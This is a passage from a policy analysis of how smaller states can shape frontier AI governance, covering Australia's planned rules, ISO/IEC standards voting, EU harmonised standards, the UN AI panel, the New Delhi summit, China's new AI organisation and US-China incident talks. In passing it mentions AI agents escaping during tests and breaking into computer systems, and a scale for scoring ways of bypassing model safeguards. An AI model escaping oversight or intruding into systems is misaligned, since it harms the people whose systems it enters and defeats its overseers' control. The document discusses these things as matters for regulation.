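| Risk | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Identify and manage serious risks |
| Outside testing | Independent evaluators in most cases under the code; the AI Office can demand access | Allow independent evaluation |
| Incidents | Report serious incidents, with fixed periods under the code | Notify the government rapidly, with the period undecided |
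| Safety framework | Write one under the code and give it to the AI Office | Maintain and publish one |
| Penalties | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | "Significant", with the amount undecided |

The proposed security duty covers "all stages of development and deployment", so it could apply to an agent that escapes during a test. If Parliament keeps this wording, Australia might avoid the dispute over the research exemption that the Commission now faces. The proposal is narrower in other ways, because it does not address copyright or require companies to disclose their training data.

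The Australian government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, argued that nobody should be able to escape responsibility by claiming they didn't know what a system might do. Such an offence would be much harsher than the EU's fines for developers, but the government has so far promised only to examine it. The review also recommended exploring protection for companies that report incidents, which could make them less likely to hide incidents for fear of prosecution.

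Companies do not yet know whether Australia's planned rules for frontier AI will apply to them. The government has not published a draft law, a threshold for what counts as a frontier model or a date for introducing a bill. It hopes the rules will build trust and attract investment, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

### What a smaller market can demand

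Australia has about one-sixteenth of the EU's population, so a developer would lose much less by leaving. Australia would therefore have little leverage if it alone made a demand that was expensive to meet. The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* argues that AI companies are counting on growth in wealthy markets such as Australia, but that a company can dismiss one country's concerns more easily than a bloc's.

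Overlap with EU rules makes Australia's conditions easier for developers to meet. A developer that has already written a safety framework and arranged outside tests for the AI Office can give much of the same material to a regulator in Canberra. This takes little extra work, so even a small market can be worth the effort. Other states without frontier developers would benefit from EU regulation in the same way, though they would have the most leverage when asking for things the EU already requires.

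Australia could also influence other governments by example. The Lowy Institute notes that other countries see Australia as a leader in regulating social media. If several of them adopted AI rules similar to Australia's, companies would find it harder to ignore any one country's rules, even if they never voluntarily applied Australian rules worldwide.

The American government could make these conditions harder to maintain. Later in November, Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. Australia could then lose the investment its government hopes to attract with the new rules, though such a tax would not stop Australians from using American models.

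## Formal standards bodies

Australia has too few customers to impose expensive conditions on frontier developers by itself, but it has the same vote as the United States on international AI standards, because the procedural rules in ISO/IEC (2026), which govern the main committee on AI, give each country one vote. Trade law makes these standards more attractive, since governments are supposed to base product regulations on international standards where these exist. A state with no influence over Anthropic's safety policy could therefore try to get a formal standard adopted and hope that other countries write it into their laws.

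The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has 170 national standards bodies as members, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets standards for electrical and electronic goods, and runs the committee on AI, SC 42, jointly with ISO. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, has 194 member states and also admits companies and universities.

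In ISO, each country's vote belongs to its national standards body, which may be private, like the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). A minister who wants to use that vote must persuade the body, which has to consider all relevant domestic interests, including those of companies.

### The link to trade law

Under Article 2.4 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, which are compulsory rules about products. This includes standards that are close to completion. Members may depart from a standard if it would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim.

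If SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, published a standard for testing models' cyber abilities, the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade would normally require a country that later made such tests compulsory to base its rules on that standard. The agreement also presumes that a regulation in line with an international standard is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, unless a complainant proves otherwise. Australia could use that presumption to defend its planned rules for frontier developers, but the presumption would not stop an American president from threatening tariffs.

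The argument has several weak points. Article 2.4 restricts governments, so Anthropic could keep its own thresholds. The agreement covers products, but a customer who sends questions to a server in another country seems to be buying a service. *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* argues that AI blurs the division between goods and services, on which much of trade law depends. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* describes how governments already raise AI rules in the agreement's WTO committee, but it also examines the legal difficulties of applying the agreement to AI.

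The rule can even hurt a state without a frontier developer. If American companies persuaded SC 42 to adopt a lenient standard, a country with a stricter law might have to justify the difference.

How a standard was written also affects its legal status. The WTO's principles for international standards include openness, transparency and consensus. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for scoring methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. That scale would not meet the WTO's principles just because many companies used it.

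### From proposal to publication

Suppose that Singapore's standards body wants a common method for testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. It could take the idea to SC 42, where participating members must vote on every ballot and contribute to meetings, while observers may comment. Under the ISO/IEC rules, the proposal would go through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to continue |
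|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote, normally for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of those voting in favour, and at least five members that supply experts |
| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee | Members comment for 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus among participating members, as judged by the chair |
| Enquiry | All national bodies may vote for 12 weeks | The two voting tests described below |
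| Approval | All national bodies may vote on the final draft for six weeks | The same two tests |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes the standard | No further vote |

Singapore would have an early advantage, because the proposer nominates the project leader and should supply a first draft if it can. A country that brings a finished text and an engineer to defend it can strongly influence what the others discuss. Members that vote against the proposal must explain why, or their votes do not count.

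The working group's experts act in a personal capacity, even though national bodies appoint most of them. Consensus means that no important part of the interests concerned keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue, so it does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders alone decide whether consensus exists, and they can go ahead over an objection that they have tried in good faith to resolve. The objector may then appeal.

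If an enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. A project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months is cancelled automatically, unless the committee has obtained the one extension it is allowed, of up to 12 months.

### A vote of 36 participating members

A draft must pass two tests at the enquiry and approval stages. At least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against, including votes from national bodies outside the committee. If all 36 participating members of a committee vote for or against, and nobody else votes, the sums are:

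36 × 2/3 = 24 votes needed in favour

36 × 1/4 = 9 votes allowed against

The limit on opposition is harder to meet. A draft with 24 votes in favour would have 12 against, which is more than the quarter allowed, so it needs 27 votes in favour and any ten members can block it. Outside votes change these numbers because they increase the total from which the quarter is calculated.

| Participating members for | Participating members against | Outside votes in favour needed to pass |
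|---|---|---|
| 27 | 9 | None |
| 26 | 10 | 4 |
| 25 | 11 | 8 |
| 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 23 | 13 | The draft fails regardless |

Outside bodies can also defeat a draft that the whole committee supports. If all 36 participating members voted in favour, 13 outside votes against would defeat the draft, because 13 is more than a quarter of the 49 votes cast. A country that cannot afford to send experts to SC 42 therefore still has some power at the end of the process.

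Abstentions do not count, so each remaining vote carries more weight. If 12 of the 36 members abstained and no non-members voted, seven votes against a draft could block it. The rules encourage national bodies to abstain if they lack expert input, which probably reduces the influence of poorer countries most.

Neither the United States nor China can pass or block a draft standard alone. But a national body that votes against a draft must give technical reasons. It could argue that a test measures the wrong thing, but its vote would be much less likely to count if its only complaint was that a foreign company decides who may use the model.

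### What the standards cover

SC 42 has grown quickly, from six published standards in December 2020 (archived ISO page) to 45 now (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*). Its work includes basic concepts, data, trustworthiness and applications, according to the committee's overview, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). NorwAI's *ISO/IEC standardization of AI* explains that one early standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines AI terms so that engineers and regulators in different countries can use the same words.

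The best-known formal AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must have a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, monitor how its systems perform, and correct problems. It can then ask an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard. Both hospitals that buy AI software and companies that build frontier models can use the standard.

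An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives little information about how dangerous a particular model is. The standard requires a process for managing risk but does not set a capability level at which a company must withhold a model. Two certified companies could therefore test equally capable models and make opposite decisions about release.

No formal standard yet appears to specify how to test whether a frontier model could help someone develop biological weapons, or what test result should delay its release. Companies' own policies and the EU's code of practice address these questions, but they are not formal standards. This matters to countries such as Singapore and Australia because an equal vote on the committee gives them no influence over questions it has not taken up.

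### Harmonised standards in the EU

European standards bodies have a more direct connection to the law. The European Commission can ask CEN and CENELEC, two organisations of national standards bodies, to write standards that explain how to meet an EU law. Their joint committee on AI is JTC 21. The Commission checks whether each finished standard matches the AI Act and, if it does, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, so regulators start by assuming that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can use another method but has to show that it works.

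These standards mainly concern high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring, rather than frontier models. The first, EN 18286, covers quality management. Providers of high-risk systems can use it to organise how they govern, document and control a system throughout its life, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission published the reference to it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

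The remaining standards are late. CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline in autumn 2025 and then aimed for the end of 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* (2026). In his newsletter, Adam Leon Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, the bodies' limited resources, and JTC 21's need to find agreement among an unusually large and diverse membership. He adds that JTC 21 could not copy everything from international standards, because some of the AI Act's requirements had no equivalent in them.

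When the EU postponed its high-risk rules in 2026, its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cited the late standards as one reason compliance had been harder than expected. A technical committee's delay therefore helped to postpone duties that an elected parliament had approved, even though the committee had no legislative power.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to speed up the work. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft could skip the formal vote if national members approved it at the enquiry stage, and JTC 21 would deal with their comments in the next version. A small group would also finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that the measures could undermine consensus. Their concern is reasonable, since a standard could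 gain legal effect before anyone had fixed a serious fault that a country had found in the draft.

Britain, Norway and Switzerland are outside the EU, but their national standards bodies belong to CEN and CENELEC, so they can help write standards for a law their parliaments did not pass.

### Who takes part

ANSI, the American standards body, runs SC 42's secretariat, according to ISO. It also runs the secretariat of the parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, according to JTC 1's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024). A secretariat nominates the committee's chair, arranges meetings and prepares drafts for circulation. It must act in a "purely international capacity", and the parent committee's members must approve the chair by a two-thirds majority. These safeguards prevent ANSI from giving orders, but handling the drafts and the agenda still gives it more influence than its single vote alone.

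Companies can take part through national delegations and through outside organisations with liaison status. Organisations with the closest form of liaison can propose new standards and appoint experts to working groups. At SC 42, these include MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, which both have large American technology companies as members. The European Commission, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation have the same status.

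Outsiders cannot easily measure the companies' share of the work. ISO's public page on SC 42 names the chair but not the experts or their employers, and the working documents require an account. Similar questions about JTC 21 led to a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions. The complainant had asked the Commission about the committee's transparency rules and the range of experts on it. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

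Groups without commercial interests do take part in drafting standards. The European consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and argued for clear requirements and accountability, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). We cannot infer from its involvement how often the companies' experts outnumbered it.

Many countries are absent. In December 2020 SC 42 had 31 participating and 16 observing members, far fewer than ISO's 170 members. Travel and experts' time are expensive, and a large company can pay for them more easily than a small country's standards body can. A participating member that misses two meetings in a row and has no experts in the technical work can be made an observer. As an observer, it can still vote on enquiry and final drafts but not on which projects to start.

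China has been more visible at the ITU. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies including ZTE and Dahua were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance, and that developing countries often adopt the ITU's standards as policy. Houlin Zhao, a Chinese engineer, led the agency from 2015 to 2022, and an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, succeeded him. Influence over surveillance standards could help Chinese companies sell their products abroad, but it would not give China control over how anyone tests a frontier model.

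### The Seoul summit

ISO, IEC and the ITU tried to widen participation at a summit on AI standards in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. ISO expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries. About 270 people from 49 countries came, according to ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026). Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards* (2025) reported that attendance was by personal invitation, which fits poorly with the aim of openness.

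In a joint statement, the three organisations committed themselves to:

- Consider how AI affects people and society when they develop standards.
- Improve their understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other.
- Strengthen an inclusive community of people who write and use AI standards.
- Work with governments and companies to train people.

The training could help countries that have a vote but no experts. But the statement contains no budget, deadline or target for participation, so nobody can use it to check whether more countries are taking part in drafting.

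The organisations have also helped to build a public database of more than 700 AI standards and technical reports, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*. The database makes standards easier to find, but it lists far more documents than a small standards body can follow, so such a body will have to choose a few subjects and perhaps divide the work with its neighbours.

### Could a formal standard restrain the leader?

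Equal votes dilute American power inside a committee, since ten of the 36 members could block a text that the United States wanted. But blocking does little to help states that want to replace the companies' rules. If SC 42 cannot agree on a test, each developer keeps its own, and the de facto standard remains in place. States without frontier developers need people who can write a better text and a majority to support it.

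The objection that American firms write the drafts is therefore serious. A competing source of drafts would be a better answer than keeping those firms out, because their engineers know things about frontier models that few others do. Members of the international network of testing institutes could turn their shared work on methods into a proposal and submit it through their national standards bodies. The network cannot yet propose a standard in its own name because ISO does not list it among SC 42's liaison organisations.

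Speed is harder to fix. The normal periods for voting and comment add up to 38 weeks:

12 + 8 + 12 + 6 = 38

If a country had filed a proposal on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, those periods would have lasted until 29 December even if drafting had taken no time. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. A detailed test written for Mythos Preview would probably have been too easy for Mythos 5.2.

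SC 42 could avoid some of this by standardising the parts of testing that change slowly. A standard could say what a developer must report, how independent its outside testers must be, and how they should record a failed safeguard, while the testers kept updating the tests. The developer would still decide whether to release, but other governments could at least compare the evidence behind that decision.

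The rules also offer a faster option, the Technical Specification, for subjects that are still developing. After the first ballot it needs only one eight-week vote, and two-thirds of the participating members voting can approve it. With 36 votes, 24 would be enough, compared with 27 for a full standard. The disadvantage is that SC 42 could publish competing specifications, and developers could then choose the one they preferred.

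A committee can also adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published, if the market urgently needs it. Anthropic and its partners could offer their scoring scale this way. Other countries could then vote to accept or reject it, but American companies would have written the text.

Even a good standard would be voluntary until a customer or a law required it. California already makes large developers explain how they incorporate international standards, so a standard for frontier AI could have some effect there without a new law. A health ministry could require it in contracts with AI suppliers, and Australia could refer to it in its planned rules.

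## The United Nations, the New Delhi summit and China's AI organisation

Standards committees have not yet taken up the questions that most concern states without a frontier developer, such as when a company should withhold a dangerous model and who may use it. Governments can instead raise those questions in political forums, which in 2026 included a new scientific panel and yearly dialogue at the United Nations, a summit in New Delhi, and an organisation that China founded in Shanghai.

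For these states, influence means getting a developer to change how it examines, releases or shares its models, and a large attendance or a long declaration doesn't show that this has happened. The table lists attendance, declarations and changes by developers separately. It also includes the talks between the United States and China, which other states cannot join.

| Forum | Who took part | Agreed text | Known change in a developer's conduct |
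|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue | 40 experts on the panel, 163 countries at the dialogue | A resolution on how both bodies work | None |
| New Delhi summit | More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed the outcome | A non-binding declaration | None, though some companies made voluntary promises |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding members, with seven more signing two weeks later | A founding agreement | None |
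| US-China dialogue | Two governments | An understanding that they will hold talks and warn each other of incidents | None |

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly decided in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. It settled the details on 26 August 2025 in the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

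The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They publish one report a year summarising existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and can add shorter briefs. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can point out that companies set their own safety thresholds but cannot tell them which thresholds to use. The Assembly gave the panel no power to inspect a model or demand documents from a company.

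The Assembly also limited the panel and the dialogue to non-military matters. The panel takes this to exclude the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military. The panel therefore does not cover part of a subject on which Anthropic and other developers have written their own thresholds.

Candidates applied through an open call. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 of them, according to UN Secretary-General António Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then recommended 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. The United States, China and Germany each have two members on the panel, and 34 other countries have one each. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist,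 and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

Bengio also leads a separate scientific review, which more than 100 experts published in February. Its advisory panel had nominees from more than 30 countries, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The two reviews overlap, and the UN panel repeatedly cites the February review. The UN panel differs in that every UN member could vote on who sits on it.

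The panel has little guaranteed money. The Assembly told the UN to support it "within existing resources" and invited governments, companies and foundations to contribute. An AI developer could therefore help fund the panel that assesses its industry, although the Assembly wants all contributions made public.

### The American objection and the case for universal membership

The UN General Assembly adopted the August 2025 resolution without a vote, according to its records. The United States could have requested a vote. On the same day, it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to UN Press's *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

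The United States asked for a vote on appointing the members of the UN's AI panel. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to UN Press' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members cast no vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

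The American delegate objected to the panel and the dialogue "with sovereignty in mind", calling them a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. In her view, the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

Neither body can regulate anything, so the objection doesn't describe their present powers well, though it is more reasonable as a worry about what might come next. The co-chairs of the second dialogue must hold talks between governments to agree on priorities for international AI governance. The conclusions will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy during the Assembly session that starts in September 2027. A government that wants no global rules has good reason to object before that process gains support.

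The UN is also slow. The panel published its first report 22 months after the Assembly decided to create the panel, and developers replaced their best models several times in that period. And the UN's universal membership gives a voice to America's rivals, some of whom would be glad to see American companies held back.

Sovereignty is a less convincing reason, because a UN report cannot change what an American company may sell at home. The American order of June 2026, however, took a product away from users in every other country.

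Most of the governments that spoke in the debate disagreed with the United States. Uruguay, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, asked for international frameworks that would guarantee developing countries a fair part in AI governance. Spain's delegate argued that AI creates an interdependence that no state can govern alone. Close American allies, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, joined the EU's statement welcoming the panel. Britain also supported the panel but urged its members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

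The best argument for universal membership is that the other forums are missing so many states. The UN's trade and development agency counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. No African or Latin American country was on the reported list for Claude Mythos in June. At the UN, those countries' governments can speak without an invitation. The United States and China, where companies build nearly all frontier models, are also members.

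But the UN cannot bind the United States without its consent, and the vote in February showed how unlikely that consent is. Small states can be heard at the UN because membership is universal, but to affect what a developer does, they would still need a government with authority over that developer to act on what they say.

### What the panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) presented its preliminary report in July 2026, which confirmed that AI development is concentrated. American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, and private companies produced 91 per cent of the 107.

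The panel found that risk thresholds remain "defined by the developers, without standardized evaluation or external verification". Companies also design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Most governments, even in rich countries, lack the technical staff to judge those results.

One reason for smaller states to want a say in testing is that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Safeguards may also fail to fit local habits. In East Africa, for example, a fraudster might use a model to write messages in a local language to customers of a mobile money service. A developer that tests mainly in English could miss this, and a government relying on its results would then miss it too.

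The panel warned that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. It listed possible remedies, including regional testing institutes, secondments of technical staff to regulators, and coalitions of countries that pool money, data and computing power. It also mentioned Guterres's proposed Global Fund on AI. The panel did not suggest that these measures would give every country access to the next model like Mythos, because it expected national security concerns to keep restricting access to the most powerful models.

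In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) accuses the UN of reinforcing the concentration that its own panel describes. The criticism has some merit, since the panel itself observes that wider access to computing power would open new markets for suppliers. If a global fund paid for poor countries to rent American cloud services, more people would use AI but the same companies would set the terms. A fund that paid for testing institutes would do more to change who can question those terms.

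The panel can only summarise published research, so much of the report will be familiar to specialists. It is more useful to a ministry with no AI specialists. An official in Dakar can cite a broad consensus among experts from 37 countries, including the United States and China, instead of relying on a company's account of its own product. The panel found limited evidence on how well existing governance instruments work, and it plans a brief on that subject, among others.

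### The dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days, open to all UN members. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss cooperation and share what has worked. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 with delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, gave higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026).

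Governments did not negotiate a declaration. Under the Assembly's rules, the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw views converging in four areas:

- AI could do much for development, provided that countries build the capacity to use it and weigh the risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries benefit, and closing them will take sustained investment.
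- Developers and governments must consider human rights throughout an AI system's life, and protect children in particular.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The last point comes closest to criticising the United States and its companies, but it contains no names or requests. The meeting opened five days after foreign users regained access to Claude Fable 5, yet none of the four points mentions restricted models or testing before release. They gave governments that had lost access in June no new argument against Anthropic or the Commerce Department.

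Some participants had wanted more. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress (South Centre, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). Guterres warned that the longer AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have, and told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

The next dialogue is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs come from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean country of about 50,000 people that would be unlikely to lead a discussion of frontier AI in any other forum. The co-chairs will also run the talks on priorities for international governance. If those talks produce a specific request, such as notifying states when an AI agent breaks into their systems, countries could measure developers' conduct against it. Another general summary,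 like the one from Geneva, would not let them do this.

### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit from 16 February 2026, four days after the vote on the UN panel. It was the latest in the series of summits that began at Bletchley Park, and the first in a developing country. BISI described it beforehand as the first opportunity for Global South countries to lead on AI governance.

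The Indian government used that opportunity to shift the focus from the dangers of frontier models, the main subject at the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, to practical benefits and wider access to computing power, data and models. This suited countries with few AI companies, whose immediate difficulty was getting useful systems at all. It also left less room to discuss who decides when a model is too dangerous to release, a question that was raised but not settled in Seoul.

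The summit's declaration called for secure and trustworthy AI and referred to a voluntary charter on spreading access to basic AI resources. More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, including the United States and China. The United States had refused to sign the final statement of the previous summit, held in Paris in February 2025, as had Britain.

The United States signed the declaration but still opposed global rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. He argued that bureaucracy and central control would keep people from benefiting from the technology. Signing was compatible with this position because the declaration was not binding. India got the American signature by asking for voluntary cooperation.

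Some developers separately promised in New Delhi to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Better testing could help with the weakness in safeguards that the UN panel later described. Both promises are voluntary, and neither affects who may use a restricted model.

When India sought access to Mythos in April, within two months of the summit, the charter gave it no claim on Anthropic or Washington. India eventually got places in Anthropic's programme, but so did Switzerland and New Zealand, which had not hosted a summit.

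### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own AI organisation on 26 July 2025 at its annual AI conference in Shanghai, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). Premier Li Qiang warned the delegates, many of them from developing countries, that AI could become a "monopoly". Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* describes an offer of training, research partnerships and shared open-source models. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the plan as a response to the Global South's call for help in closing the digital divide.

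Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Before then, no country had formally announced that it would join. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed for China, and Guterres attended. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The Asian members include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University (2026) reports that seven more countries signed on 31 July (Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam), which would bring the total to 36.

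Many more countries attended the conference that opened the next day than joined the organisation. The conference drew representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). It also produced two action plans, one on cooperation and development and the other on ethics.

The agreement describes the organisation as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and works through "extensive consultation", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). How much a small member can gain depends more on the voting rules and on who provides the resources. Togo could have a real say in the organisation's work if each member has one vote and the budget does not come mainly from Beijing. But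 if China supplies the money, staff and models, consultation may amount to little more than choosing from what China offers.

The members probably had different reasons for joining. Russia, Cuba and Iran are under American sanctions and are unlikely to get official access to the best American models, so they lost nothing by signing. For Laos or Togo, free training and models they can run on their own computers are useful whatever they think of Chinese influence. Brazil and Indonesia have more choice. Joining gives them a second place to seek help and shows Washington that they have alternatives, without requiring them to give up American products.

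None of the countries that reportedly had access to Mythos in June are among the named members. A government that hopes for approval from American officials has a reason to avoid a Chinese organisation, particularly when nobody has published the criteria. Other governments may doubt that China would accept rules for its own developers. The Chinese government also wants to set standards, so a country that switched from American terms to Chinese ones would still be following terms set by another country.

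The organisation does have one advantage over the UN in influencing developers, because China belongs to it and can give orders to Chinese companies. The other members could ask China to have those companies test their models in Swahili or Lao, or give notice before withdrawing a service. They have no comparable way to influence Anthropic or OpenAI. If a Chinese developer made such a concession, it would be the first real evidence that membership has practical benefits.

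China has not presented the organisation as a replacement for the UN. China's delegate supported the scientific panel in February and urged it to treat help for developing countries as a "core issue". China says its own organisation is also meant to help those countries.

### Talks between the United States and China

Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a July 2026 briefing for participants in an AI policy dialogue, described the United States and China as moving further apart. By September, the two countries had agreed to talk to each other about AI incidents.

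*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an earlier attempt at talks that failed. American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, but the Chinese side treated these as theoretical and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, thought the Chinese saw any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". The Trump administration at first showed little interest in reviving the talks. Officials told the newspaper that this changed because Mythos alarmed both governments.

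On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security (LB.ua, *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week but reached no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The White House did announce a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

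The United States and China would need to define what counts as an incident for their planned AI incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected only more serious events to qualify, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on.

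Those domestic reporting rules could matter more to other countries than the channel. If OpenAI had to tell American officials promptly about every serious escape by one of its agents, those officials could warn third countries. Third countries now depend on the company to tell them, as Australia did after the Medicare breach.

Progress since September has been slow. VOA (2026) reported that the notification system was still not working in mid-November and that the two sides were relying on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said he also expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik.

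Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi called on both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

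Other countries would benefit if a call between Washington and Beijing stopped an escaped AI agent from starting a conflict. They would have less reason to welcome it if the two governments also agreed on how to test frontier models, because that agreement could become the de facto standard for everyone. The standard might be good, but testers from countries such as Kenya and Brazil would have had no chance to say what it missed.

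The two governments could reduce this problem without admitting 190 others to their talks. They could publish the testing methods they agree on and extend incident warnings to any country whose systems an agent has entered. Neither government has said it will. When reporters asked in November about a separate American-led declaration on supply chains, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI. She added that the Chinese and American governments were still in touch about their leaders' meeting.

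## Joining the American group on AI supply chains

The US State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to protect AI supply chains, in December 2025. The coalition issued the November declaration that drew China's complaint about exclusive groupings. Its members have chosen to align with the standard-setter in the hope that their chips, minerals, money or ports will earn them better treatment, and perhaps a say in American rules.

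### What the members bring

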